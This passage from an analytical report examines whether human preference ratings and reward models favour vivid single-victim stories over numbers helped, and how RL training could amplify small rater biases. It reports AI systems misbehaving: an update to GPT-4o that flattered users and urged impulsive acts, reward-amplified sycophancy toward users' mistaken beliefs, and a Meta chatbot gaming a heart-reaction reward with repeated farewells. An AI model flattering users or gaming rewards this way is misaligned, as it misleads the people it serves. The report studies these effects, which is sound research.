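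Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. If so, a picture of Rosa could easily decide a rater's choice. But their results show that judgments are unstable, not that they lean towards stories. Raters might also be steadier when they compare two answers than when they score one.

The instructions given to raters could matter because raters may disagree about what they are judging. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The second rater might choose the vivid-one answer every time and still pass a consistency check. Companies rarely publish these instructions, although OpenAI released those for InstructGPT.

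Better information may help more than a reminder to consider the numbers. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a university applicant who had taken an unfamiliar exam, and each student saw only one score. Among students who knew nothing else about the exam, the average rating rose from 5.1 out of 10 for a score of 1,100 to 5.8 for 1,400. Among those who knew that 1,100 was the worst score and 1,400 the best, it rose from 3.0 to 8.3. Raters might respond more to "20 children" if they knew how many children $3,000 usually helps, but this experiment concerned university admissions, not AI answers.

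The evidence on fatigue is weaker still. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that long periods of stressful work may change what raters reward. They define a rater's state as the person's feelings, attention and self-control while rating. They suggest that people who label disturbing material for safety training might carry the strain into their comparisons of ordinary answers. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but no findings. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, with less about people who compare answers.

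Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also explain why collecting more labels might not solve the problem. If tiredness made some raters favour Rosa and others favour the programme, the effects would tend to cancel out. But suppose that rested raters choose vivid-one over plain-many 50% of the time, tired raters choose it 70% of the time, and half the labels come from tired raters. Overall, raters will choose vivid-one 60% of the time, and collecting more labels under the same conditions will only make the estimate of that figure more precise.

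Their audit would check for intense emotional language and quick reassurance, so even a positive result would not show that tired raters overlook numbers. A researcher could test that directly by giving raters the two plain answers at the start and end of a shift and varying how many children the programme would help.

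## Do preference data and reward models favour emotional answers?

Researchers have measured whether people rate AI answers higher when they use positive or emotional language, and whether reward models learn to do the same. Most of the effects they found are small, though tone mattered more in one older dataset. Nobody appears to have measured whether raters or reward models respond to the number of people an answer would help.

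### Length counts for far more than tone

The best evidence on raters comes from PRISM, the public dataset in which people scored near-identical answers inconsistently. For PRISM, 1,396 crowdworkers in 35 countries held conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each opening question, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of these answers to find out what earned a high score.

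Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of each answer and estimated how many points each feature added compared with the other answers to the same question. They controlled for the other features, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen. The table gives nine of their results, in points per standard deviation by which an answer exceeded the others on that feature.

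| Feature | What it measures | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words, on a logarithmic scale | +5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning to the question | +3.69 |
| Layout | Lines in lists, headings or bold type | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Freedom from cut-off endings and repetition | +1.58 |
| Positive sentiment | Balance of positive and negative words | +0.19 |
| Validation | Phrases such as "great question" | +0.09 |
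| Caution | Warnings and advice to consult a professional | +0.05 |
| Density | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Refusal | Refusals and reminders that the writer is an AI | −2.14 |

Positive sentiment added about a thirtieth as much as length did. There was no sign that some participants consistently valued it more than others did, so a developer could not easily remove a preference for cheerful answers by choosing different raters.

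These results count against a general preference for cheerful or flattering answers, but they are weaker evidence against a preference for vivid stories. The sentiment software only weighed positive words against negative ones. A moving account of a sick child contains many negative words, so raters could favour such accounts without raising the figure for positive sentiment. Holding the model constant could also hide part of the effect. If people like a model because its answers are always warm, the analysis attributes their preference to the model rather than to its warmth.

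An average near zero could also result from positive language helping in some conversations and hurting in others. Chen and colleagues estimated that the value of positive sentiment varied between conversations almost as much as the value of length did. For example, a cheerful tone may suit a question about a birthday party but irritate people in an argument about abortion.

Of the 12 features, density, which is based on numbers and capitalised words, is the closest to a measure of scope. Denser answers scored slightly lower, but dates, prices and place names all count towards density, so this result is weak evidence of how raters would respond to "20 children".

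If raters of charity advice behave as PRISM's participants did, length and layout could raise the rating of an answer that compares several charities more than a positive tone raises the rating of one that tells a single child's story. The comparison is likely to be longer and more likely to contain a list.

### What raters say they value

Raters might be able to report their own bias if developers asked them. Chen and colleagues tested something similar. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants had rated how important it was that an AI model be factual, helpful, creative and so on. Chen and colleagues matched seven of these qualities with features of the text. For example, they matched "factual and informative" with the density of numbers and capitalised words.

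Participants who gave a quality higher priority did not detectably give more weight to its matching feature. When a participant's priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher, the feature's weight was an average of 0.09 points higher, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.25. But those participants did give higher scores to models that other participants had judged strong on that quality, with an average link of 0.93 points.

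Chen and colleagues conclude that stated priorities reflect people's impressions of an answer and reveal little about the concrete features they reward. Those impressions may depend on features the survey never mentioned. Participants found longer answers more factual, for example. The poor match between priorities and features could also mean that some features were bad measures of the qualities they were meant to capture, since density had almost no relation to how factual people found an answer.

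Specific requests were more informative about how participants scored answers. Those who asked for shorter answers in written comments on other conversations gave length less weight.

A rater could therefore sincerely say that charity advice should help as many people as possible, and still pick the answer that reads better. Asking raters whether numbers matter to them would not show whether numbers affect their choices.

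### How much emotion reward models pick up

A reward model might exaggerate a weak preference in the ratings or miss it. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 reward models on PRISM and another 25 on Community Alignment, a dataset in which people picked the best of four answers by a single language model. Each model was trained on a different selection of people, so that each person's choices were in the training data for 20 of the 25 models and missing for the other five. This let the researchers compare how well the models predicted a choice when it was in their training data and when it was not.

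Next, they used other AI models and standard language software to label every answer for 84 features, 28 of which were emotions such as caring, grief and anger. They trained a small neural network to predict how well a reward model would match a person's choice between two answers, based on the differences between those answers. They then used a standard method to estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction.

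The table gives the average contribution that Verhoeven and colleagues reported for each group of features when the choices were new to the reward models. The figures show how much a group mattered, but not whether it helped or hurt an answer.

| Group of features | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answers | 0.44 | – |
| Length and complexity | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and related behaviour | 0.25 | 0.07 |
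| Emotions | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Politeness | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In PRISM, all 28 emotions together mattered less than half as much as length and complexity. In Community Alignment, they mattered nearly as much as length and complexity. They also mattered more than compliance, partly because one model wrote all of that dataset's answers and almost never refused a request in one answer that it had accepted in another. Verhoeven and colleagues call emotion "modestly predictive" overall.

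No single emotion stood out. In PRISM, anger contributed most, at 0.05, and the reward models tended to give angrier answers lower scores. Caring contributed 0.02 and grief 0.01. The reward models scored more caring answers slightly higher in PRISM but not in Community Alignment. The method finds associations, so the slight preference in PRISM might reflect something else that caring answers have in common.

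The comparison between familiar and new choices is relevant to carry-over, the possibility that a reward model applies a general preference for warmth to questions about aid. In PRISM, length and complexity contributed 0.15 for choices the reward models had seen in training and 0.36 for new ones. Verhoeven and colleagues infer that reward models learn rules of thumb, such as "longer is better", memorise the exceptions in their training data, and apply the rules to new pairs of answers.

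Emotion followed the same pattern more weakly, rising from 0.09 to 0.14 in PRISM and from 0.10 to 0.17 in Community Alignment. The evidence for carry-over is therefore much stronger for length than for emotion.

These reward models were small, with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They matched people's choices in only 63% of new pairs in PRISM and 69% in Community Alignment. A version three times as large gave similar results on PRISM, but companies train much larger ones.

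### An older dataset in which tone mattered more

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) found a stronger effect of tone in a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. The dataset contains 160,800 pairs of answers, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers for its early assistants. The 435-million-parameter reward model came from OpenAssistant, an open-source project.

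OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo labelled each answer as having or lacking traits such as helpfulness and eloquence, and marked its sentiment as negative, neutral or positive. Revel and colleagues then compared answers to the same prompt to estimate how much each label added to the reward model's score. They did this for the finished reward model and an earlier version, which OpenAssistant had trained on three other datasets but not Anthropic's.

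| Label | Points before Anthropic's data | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment, per step | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 |

The finished model's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2, so 0.77 points is a modest share of the range, but a difference that size could still change the outcome of many comparisons. With β at 1, the preference formula would give a positive answer a 68% chance of beating an otherwise equally good neutral one.

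The raters' choices showed the same tendency. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the average sentiment was 0.21 for the answers they preferred and 0.13 for those they rejected. GPT-4 Turbo classified 32% of the preferred answers as eloquent, compared with 27% of the rejected ones.

The earlier version already rewarded positive answers, so Anthropic's raters cannot be the only source of this preference. After training on their choices, the reward for positive sentiment rose slightly and the reward for eloquence fell substantially. If raters were simply swayed by eloquence, we would expect both to rise.

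Revel and colleagues also tested the effect of tone by having a language model reword a random 1% of the answers while keeping their meaning, then scoring the new versions. The share of pairs in which the reward model agreed with the rater fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when rewording made the preferred answer less positive, and by 12% when it made the rejected answer more positive. Changes in eloquence had no reliable effect. This is better evidence that tone itself matters, although rewording can change more than tone.

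The estimates for sentiment and eloquence may be unreliable for two reasons. When Revel and colleagues had two smaller models label a sample of the answers, the smaller models' labels for these features were sometimes unrelated to GPT-4 Turbo's, so a different labeller might have produced quite different figures. The list of features also omitted length. Eloquent answers are probably longer, so some of the 0.81 points attributed to eloquence may be due to length, which had the largest effect in PRISM.

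The content of Anthropic's dataset may also explain why tone mattered more there than in PRISM. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers for part of it, so a negative tone may often have come with hostile or offensive content. Revel and colleagues accounted for insults and discrimination, but perhaps not for every kind of unpleasantness. A reward model that learned from such examples to avoid nastiness would not necessarily score the story of a sick child above a table of charities.

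### Empathy and storytelling

An answer can show empathy without being positive. Verhoeven and colleagues labelled whether each answer acknowledged the user's emotional state. In Community Alignment, the reward models predicted people's choices better when people preferred the answer that acknowledged it. When two answers differed on this label, it was among the features that mattered most, but in PRISM it had little effect.

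But these estimates are uncertain, because the two answers differed in this way in only about 0.2% of Community Alignment pairs (roughly 300) and 0.9% of PRISM pairs. They also concern sympathy for the user, and someone who asks where to send $3,000 may not be in distress. Raters who like answers that comfort the user may not also like answers that describe a suffering stranger.

There is some evidence that reward models are poor judges of stories. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing reward models on sets of four stories written from the same premise. The reward models had to pick the best story in each set. AI models had usually chosen the correct answer by vote, and people had then checked it. The reward models were right between 15% and 50% of the time, and four of them did worse than the 25% expected from random guessing.

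Xia and colleagues also found that reward models tended to prefer AI-written stories to human-written ones. This makes it less likely that reward models' preferences closely match readers' taste in stories. But every option in the test was a story, so the results do not show whether a reward model would prefer an anecdote to a statistic when a user asks for advice.

### No label for the number of people

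None of the preference datasets in these studies has a label for how many people an answer's recommendation would affect, and there may be no public dataset that does. Researchers can therefore use existing ratings to estimate how much raters value length, sentiment or refusal, but not how much they value helping 200 people instead of 20.

The labels in Anthropic's dataset record which answer a rater found less harmful, but not how serious the harm was or whether the difference between the answers was trivial or serious. The prompts meant to provoke harmful answers all count equally, although Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), who audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, found that they ranged from a question about alphabet soup to requests about violent crime.

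Chehbouni and colleagues also read about 4,200 of the answers that raters had preferred as less harmful. Around 44% were still harmful, and raters had picked those only because the alternative was worse.

Questions about aid also seem to be rare. Chehbouni and colleagues found that conversations in the helpful part of the dataset were often about cooking, history or holidays. Verhoeven and colleagues ran an automated search of PRISM and Community Alignment for recurring differences between preferred and rejected answers. The differences it found involved recipe ingredients, one-word replies, concern for the environment and "evocative, experiential descriptions", but not how many people an action would help. The search could identify at most 32 kinds of difference in each dataset, so it could have missed a rare one.

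Researchers would learn more by writing new answers to test this than by searching these datasets for questions about donations, disasters or public health and adding the numbers by hand. The existing answers would also differ in length, accuracy and style, and there might be too few pairs to separate these influences.

### The missing experiment

Starting from the four answers about Rosa, the girl who needs an eye operation, a researcher would vary three things independently: the tone (vivid or plain), the recommendation (Rosa's operation or the programme against eye infections) and the number of children whose sight the programme would save (2, 20, 200 or 2,000). This gives 16 answers. The researcher would then write similar sets for other causes, such as malaria or clean water, so that the result did not depend on one girl's story.

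The answers would need to be equally long and free of lists, because length and lists mattered so much in PRISM. Each rater would see only one of the four numbers for a given cause, because seeing 20 and then 200 would draw attention to the difference. Most raters would choose between two answers, as in ordinary preference data. A separate group would score one answer at a time, to show whether comparing answers makes people more sensitive to the number.

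We can describe the possible results with a simple formula for an answer's score:

r = a·vivid + b·programme + c·programme·log₁₀(n) + d·vivid·operation

Here n is the number of children whose sight the programme would save. The other variables are 1 if they describe the answer and 0 otherwise. The coefficient a is a rater's general liking for vivid writing, and b is a preference for the programme whatever the number of children. The coefficient c is the value of a tenfold increase in that number, and d is the extra appeal of vivid writing when it describes the single child. Complete scope neglect would make c zero, and the identifiable victim effect would make d positive.

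The most useful comparison would be between the vivid answer that recommends the operation and the plain answer that recommends the programme, because it would show how many children it takes to outweigh a moving description. Suppose a is 0.8, b is 0.2 and d is 0.4. The vivid answer then scores 1.2, and the plain one scores 0.2 plus c for every tenfold increase in n. If c is 1, the two answers tie when the programme would save the sight of 10 children. If c is 0.2, they tie only at 100,000 children.

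This comparison also makes it less likely that nearly all raters will choose the programme whatever the number, as they might if both answers were plain. The researcher would still need the other pairs to estimate a, b and d separately. The experiment would need about 360 raters for each number to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share choosing the programme.

Anyone could score the same answers now with public reward models, without recruiting raters. But if a model's scores did not change with the number of children, that would not prove that the pattern came from raters. The researcher would therefore train one reward model on the raters' choices from the experiment and another on ordinary preference data. The researcher would also have the original language model choose between the answers before any training on ratings. If its choices were already unaffected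 by the number, the pattern probably came from pretraining.

Two patterns would support the hypothesis up to this link in the chain:

- **Direct bias:** The raters' c is close to zero, and the reward model trained on their choices gives the number less weight than the original language model did.
- **Carry-over:** The raters do respond to the number, but the reward model trained on ordinary preference data still prefers the vivid answer about Rosa when the programme would save the sight of 2,000 children. The original language model does not.

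To test for carry-over, the researcher would also have to check that language models seldom write vivid answers that recommend the programme, since a reward model that gives vivid writing higher scores would favour those answers too.

The hypothesis would fail if raters and reward models both chose the programme more often when it would save the sight of more children, and if they preferred the plain answer to the vivid one once the programme would save the sight of a few. A trained model might still neglect scope, but we would have to look for the cause outside the ratings. The hypothesis would also fail if raters ignored the number of children but the reward models trained on their choices did not, because the raters' bias would then not reach the language model.

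## How could a small tilt in ratings become a large change in behaviour?

If raters prefer vivid answers 55% of the time and a reward model learns this slight preference, reinforcement learning could produce a model that writes the vivid answer 88% of the time or more. But reinforcement learning would strengthen a preference for helping more people in the same way, so the result depends on which preference is larger.

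### Why more raters do not remove a shared bias

Random errors cancel out as labels accumulate, but a bias that raters share does not. If each rater has a 55% chance of choosing a vivid answer over an equally good plain one, the preference is hard to distinguish from chance with 100 labels but unmistakable with 10,000.

Raters who work under the same conditions may also make similar judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within each group. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average bias, but it makes the bias harder to measure. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate AI answers.

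Raters seem to share at least one bias of this kind. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that raters systematically favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that this preference appears even between equally correct answers, and that a reward model that captured raters' choices perfectly could still preserve it.

### From 55% to 88%

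We can write the score that a biased reward model learns as:

r = q + k·v

In this formula, q is the answer's true quality, v is 1 for a vivid answer and 0 for a plain one, and k is a constant. If two answers are equally good, the vivid one scores k higher. If raters prefer the vivid one 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 gives k = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard solution to this problem:

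P_trained(A) = P_start(A) × exp(r_A/λ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. The exponential appears because the penalty subtracts from each answer's score λ times the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become. An answer's probability therefore rises until the amount subtracted cancels its advantage in score.

When we compare two answers, Z drops out:

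odds after training = odds before training × exp((r_A − r_B)/λ)

Suppose the model starts by writing the vivid and plain answers equally often. With λ at 0.1, a lead of 0.20 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and the even split becomes 88 to 12. With λ at 0.05, it multiplies them by about 55, and the split becomes 98 to 2.

The table shows how often the trained model would write the vivid answer, always starting from an even split.

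| Raters who prefer the vivid answer | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 53% | 53% | 56% | 77% | 92% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The model reproduces the raters' split when λ is 1 and exaggerates it when λ is smaller. The 53% row matches an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, in which strained raters supply a fifth of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely than other raters to choose one kind of answer.

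The result also depends on how common vivid answers were before training. If only one answer in ten was vivid, a 55% preference with λ at 0.1 would raise the share to 45%, not 88%. An answer that the model had zero probability of writing before training stays at zero, however high it would score.

### How a taste for vividness could change the advice

Carry-over leads to worse advice only if vivid answers tend to favour the single child. Suppose, in the example of the four answers about Rosa, that most of the model's vivid answers recommend her operation and most of its plain answers recommend the programme against eye infections. The reward model gives 0.20 points for vividness and nothing for either recommendation.

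| Answer | Before training | After training, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid-one | 30% | 62% |
| Plain-one | 10% | 3% |
| Vivid-many | 10% | 21% |
| Plain-many | 50% | 14% |

The share of answers recommending the operation rises from 40% to 65%, although no rater preferred that recommendation. If the vivid and plain answers had recommended the operation equally often before training, the share would have stayed at 40%.

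However, a small reward for helping more children would reverse this. If the reward model also gave 0.20 points for recommending the programme, only 20% of the trained model's answers would recommend the operation. Raters may well favour the programme by more than that. In Erlandsson's experiments, 87% of people who had to choose between one patient and three chose the three. If raters chose the same way, the programme would score about 1.9 points higher than the operation, more than nine times the reward for vividness.

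This doesn't settle the matter for scope neglect, because raters can prefer the larger group without caring how much larger it is. Suppose the starting model chooses between a vivid answer recommending the operation and a plain one recommending the programme. It picks the programme 50% of the time when that would save the sight of two children, and 90% when it would save the sight of 2,000. If the reward model favours the vivid answer by 0.20 points in both cases, then training with λ at 0.05 lowers those shares to 2% and 14%. Training has pushed the model's choices so far towards Rosa that the number of children now makes little difference.

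### What could strengthen or weaken the effect

These calculations assume that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly and that training continues until it reaches the best solution. The values of λ are only illustrations, and they mean little without the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ.

Developers can counter the effect by rewarding accuracy or a fair comparison of the options. An advantage of more than 0.20 points for such qualities would outweigh the reward for vividness. Developers can also stop training early or use a stronger penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of answers the reward model can score accurately and preserves some variety in what it writes.

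Few prompts concern aid, so training may do little to directly affect how a model answers them. A vivid style in those answers would mostly have to carry over from training on other questions.

The bias could also grow before reinforcement learning begins. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined part of a dataset that developers often use to train reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, close to the 55% in our example. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to add jargon, and compared four reward models' scores with the votes of three people on each pair of answers. The reward models disagreed with the majority vote on more than half of the pairs.

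A gap like this can arise even if a reward model has learned the size of the preference correctly. If it adds 0.20 points for jargon, it will score the answer with jargon higher in every pair that is otherwise equal, while people would choose that answer only 55% of the time. But this cannot explain why, across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, a reward model tended to favour answers with more of the feature when people on average slightly disliked them. The reward models did not exaggerate every preference, since they favoured flattering answers about as often as people did.

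In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested whether selecting for high scores strengthens a bias toward sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They took a set of questions in which the user was wrong, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

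The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy became more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others. This supports the idea that selection strengthens whichever tendency the reward model already scores higher.

Shapira and colleagues show that when the penalty is weak, the outcome of training can depend on a few answers with exceptionally high scores rather than on the average score. Training could therefore favour vivid answers about Rosa even if they scored worse than plain ones on average, provided the highest-scoring answers were vivid.

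### When raters disagree

So far we have assumed that every rater has a 55% chance of choosing the vivid answer. The same overall figure could come from 10% of raters who always choose it and 90% who have no preference. The reward model would learn the same lead of 0.20, and with λ at 0.1 everyone would get a model that writes the vivid answer 88% of the time.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a reward model learns from such a mixture. "Hidden context" is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or how they understood the instructions. The paper proves that ordinary preference learning combines preferences across hidden contexts by a voting rule called Borda count, which ranks each answer by the average probability that a rater would choose it over another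 answer. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to come up.

If raters differ only by random noise of the same kind for every answer, this ranking matches the answers' average value to the raters. Otherwise it may not, because a comparison does not record how strongly a rater prefers one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most of these users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the US pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, even though the few who need the grant lose far more than the others gain.

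Something similar could happen with advice about aid. Suppose 55% of raters mildly prefer the story about Rosa, while 45% think it's seriously wrong to pass over the other 20 children. The story would still get the higher score.

Borda count can also rank the majority's favourite below another answer. Suppose raters compare the vivid answer about Rosa, the plain answer recommending the programme and a vague reply that recommends nothing. Sixty per cent rank them in that order. The other 40% find the vivid answer manipulative and put it last, with the plain answer first. The vivid answer's Borda count is 60%, but the plain answer's is 70% because every rater prefers the plain answer to the vague reply. The reward model would therefore give the plain answer the highest score.

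Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should estimate a range of scores for each answer rather than one score, so that developers can see where hidden context matters. The range could reveal a split between raters who love the story and raters who hate it. It would be much less useful against a bias that nearly all raters share, because those raters would rarely disagree.

### What happened when companies trained on approval

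Meta and OpenAI have both published accounts of training a model on its users' approval. Both cases concern approval and tone rather than numbers of victims, so they are evidence about amplification but not scope neglect.

Users of Meta's chatbot mark about one answer in 1,000 with a heart, which the company calls a "love" reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million answers, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict how likely an answer was to receive one. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 language model. All three were rewarded for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

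| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The rate of hearts rose from about 0.10% to 0.13%, a relative increase of 28%. The answers also became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their average length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation.

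The reward model's highest-scoring answers were often emotional farewells, including one that ended with "Take care of yourself and know you're loved." Users tend to leave a heart when they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The version with the largest weight on hearts wrote "bye" about four times as often as the version with none, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

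Saying goodbye had been a sign that a conversation had gone well, and training turned it into a way to earn reward. A touching story could likewise earn reward in charity advice if users often left hearts on such stories. Users also leave hearts on one answer at a time, without the side-by-side comparison that helps people take numbers into account. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it might not penalise a moving story for giving the wrong figures.

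The rewards for helpfulness and safety did not prevent the extra farewells, but the effect depended on the weight given to hearts. With a weight of 0.1, the model said "bye" more often but did not repeat it turn after turn.

An update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, shows how a change in the balance of rewards can affect a widely used product. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

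Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. OpenAI's account does not include how the rewards were weighted or how much each change affected sycophancy, so we cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

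We can use the formula to see how weakening one reward might have such an effect. Suppose the main reward favours an honest answer by 0.30 points, while user feedback favours a flattering one by 0.20, so the honest answer leads by 0.10 overall. If the model gives each answer half the time before training and λ is 0.05, training reduces the flattering answer's share to 12%. If the developer instead halves the weight on the main reward, the flattering answer leads by 0.05 and its share rises to 73%.

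OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' reactions. A model that overlooked the number of people helped could be harder to catch than a sycophantic one. Users can recognise flattery when they read it, but someone who follows moving advice to pay for Rosa's operation may never find out that the same money could have saved the sight of 20 children.

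## Do trained models favour the single victim, and is human feedback the cause?

Some trained models give more to one described child than to millions of people described only by statistics, while others give less. The amount models give tends to stay flat or fall as the number of people in need rises. We don't know whether human ratings cause any of this, because no study appears to have separated the effect of ratings from the effects of the rest of post-training.

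### Five dollars and sixteen models

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) ran ten experiments on 16 language models from nine companies in March and April 2026 and collected 51,955 usable answers. Raiyan told the model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any whole number of dollars. In the first experiment, the model then saw one of two appeals for Save the Children, adapted from the letters that Small and colleagues used in Pennsylvania. One described a hungry child, such as Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and the other gave figures on hunger in Africa.

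The models gave an average of $4.06 to the named child and $3.79 in response to the figures, a Cohen's d of 0.22. Raiyan calls this about twice the effect in people, based on Lee and Feeley's 2016 estimate. But later estimates of the human effect are close to zero, so the models may have shown a bias that most people do not.

The models differ widely, which the average does not show. The table gives results for 11 of the 16. A positive d means the model gave more to the named child. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At 0 the model nearly always picks the most probable next word, and at 0.7 its answers can vary more.

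| Model | Named child | Statistics | d overall | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| LLaMA 3 70B base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 | – | 0.41 |
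| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 gave reliably more in response to the figures. Claude Opus 4.6 also gave more, but the difference was only five cents and could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the full $5 every time, so its results don't show which appeal it favours.

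The estimates for individual models are fragile. GPT-5.2 favoured the child at temperature 0 and the statistics at 0.7, while GPT-OSS-120B did the reverse. The effective sample may also be much smaller than the number of trials, because Raiyan repeated the same five versions of each appeal many times. Nearly every average in the results by temperature is a multiple of 20 cents, as we would expect if each version drew the same whole-dollar answer every time. If so, 50 answers about a named child amount to only five separate observations.

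The overall figure is uncertain too. An appendix splits the first experiment's 3,726 answers by temperature, and its averages imply a gap between the two appeals of about 17 cents, not 27, and a d of about 0.13.

The appeals differ in more than the child's name and story. Rokia's appeal promises that a gift will change her life for the better, and lists the food, schooling and medical care it will help provide. The appeal with the figures describes the famine but not what a donation would do about it. A model might favour Rokia's appeal because it promises a result.

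### More victims, but no more money

Another of Raiyan's experiments varied the number of hungry children in six steps. The average gift fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million, a drop of 28%. This decline is closer to compassion fade than to scope neglect.

The plain version of the prompt for one victim described "a child named Amara, aged 6", while the prompts for larger groups named no one. The first drop in gifts could therefore be due to the larger number of victims, the lack of an identified victim, or both. Identification can't explain the whole decline, though, because gifts fell by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of victims.

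Across all the models, the number of children explained 6% of the variation in gifts. It explained a third of the variation for one LLaMA 3 70B model, but none for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B or IBM's Granite 3.3 8B.

Raiyan argues that a rational donor would give more as the number of victims rises, but the prompts stated how many children were hungry, not how many a gift would help. A $5 donation buys the same amount of food in a small famine as in a large one, so giving the same amount in both cases could be reasonable. In the example of Rosa's eye operation, by contrast, the same $3,000 would save the sight of either one child or 20.

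Another experiment compared one sick child with eight and varied the amount of detail about them. With no details, the models gave $3.33 to the one child and $3.13 to the eight. With a full description of each child, they gave $3.60 to the one and $3.59 to the eight. Raiyan calls this "perfect quantity neglect". Unlike Kogut and Ritov's students, the models gave more to the group as well as to the single child when the children were described, so they showed no singularity effect.

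The equal gifts are hard to interpret here too. Kogut and Ritov had told their students that the drug would cost the same in total for one child as for eight. Raiyan's prompt gave no cost, so a model might have assumed that $5 would achieve less for each child in a group of eight.

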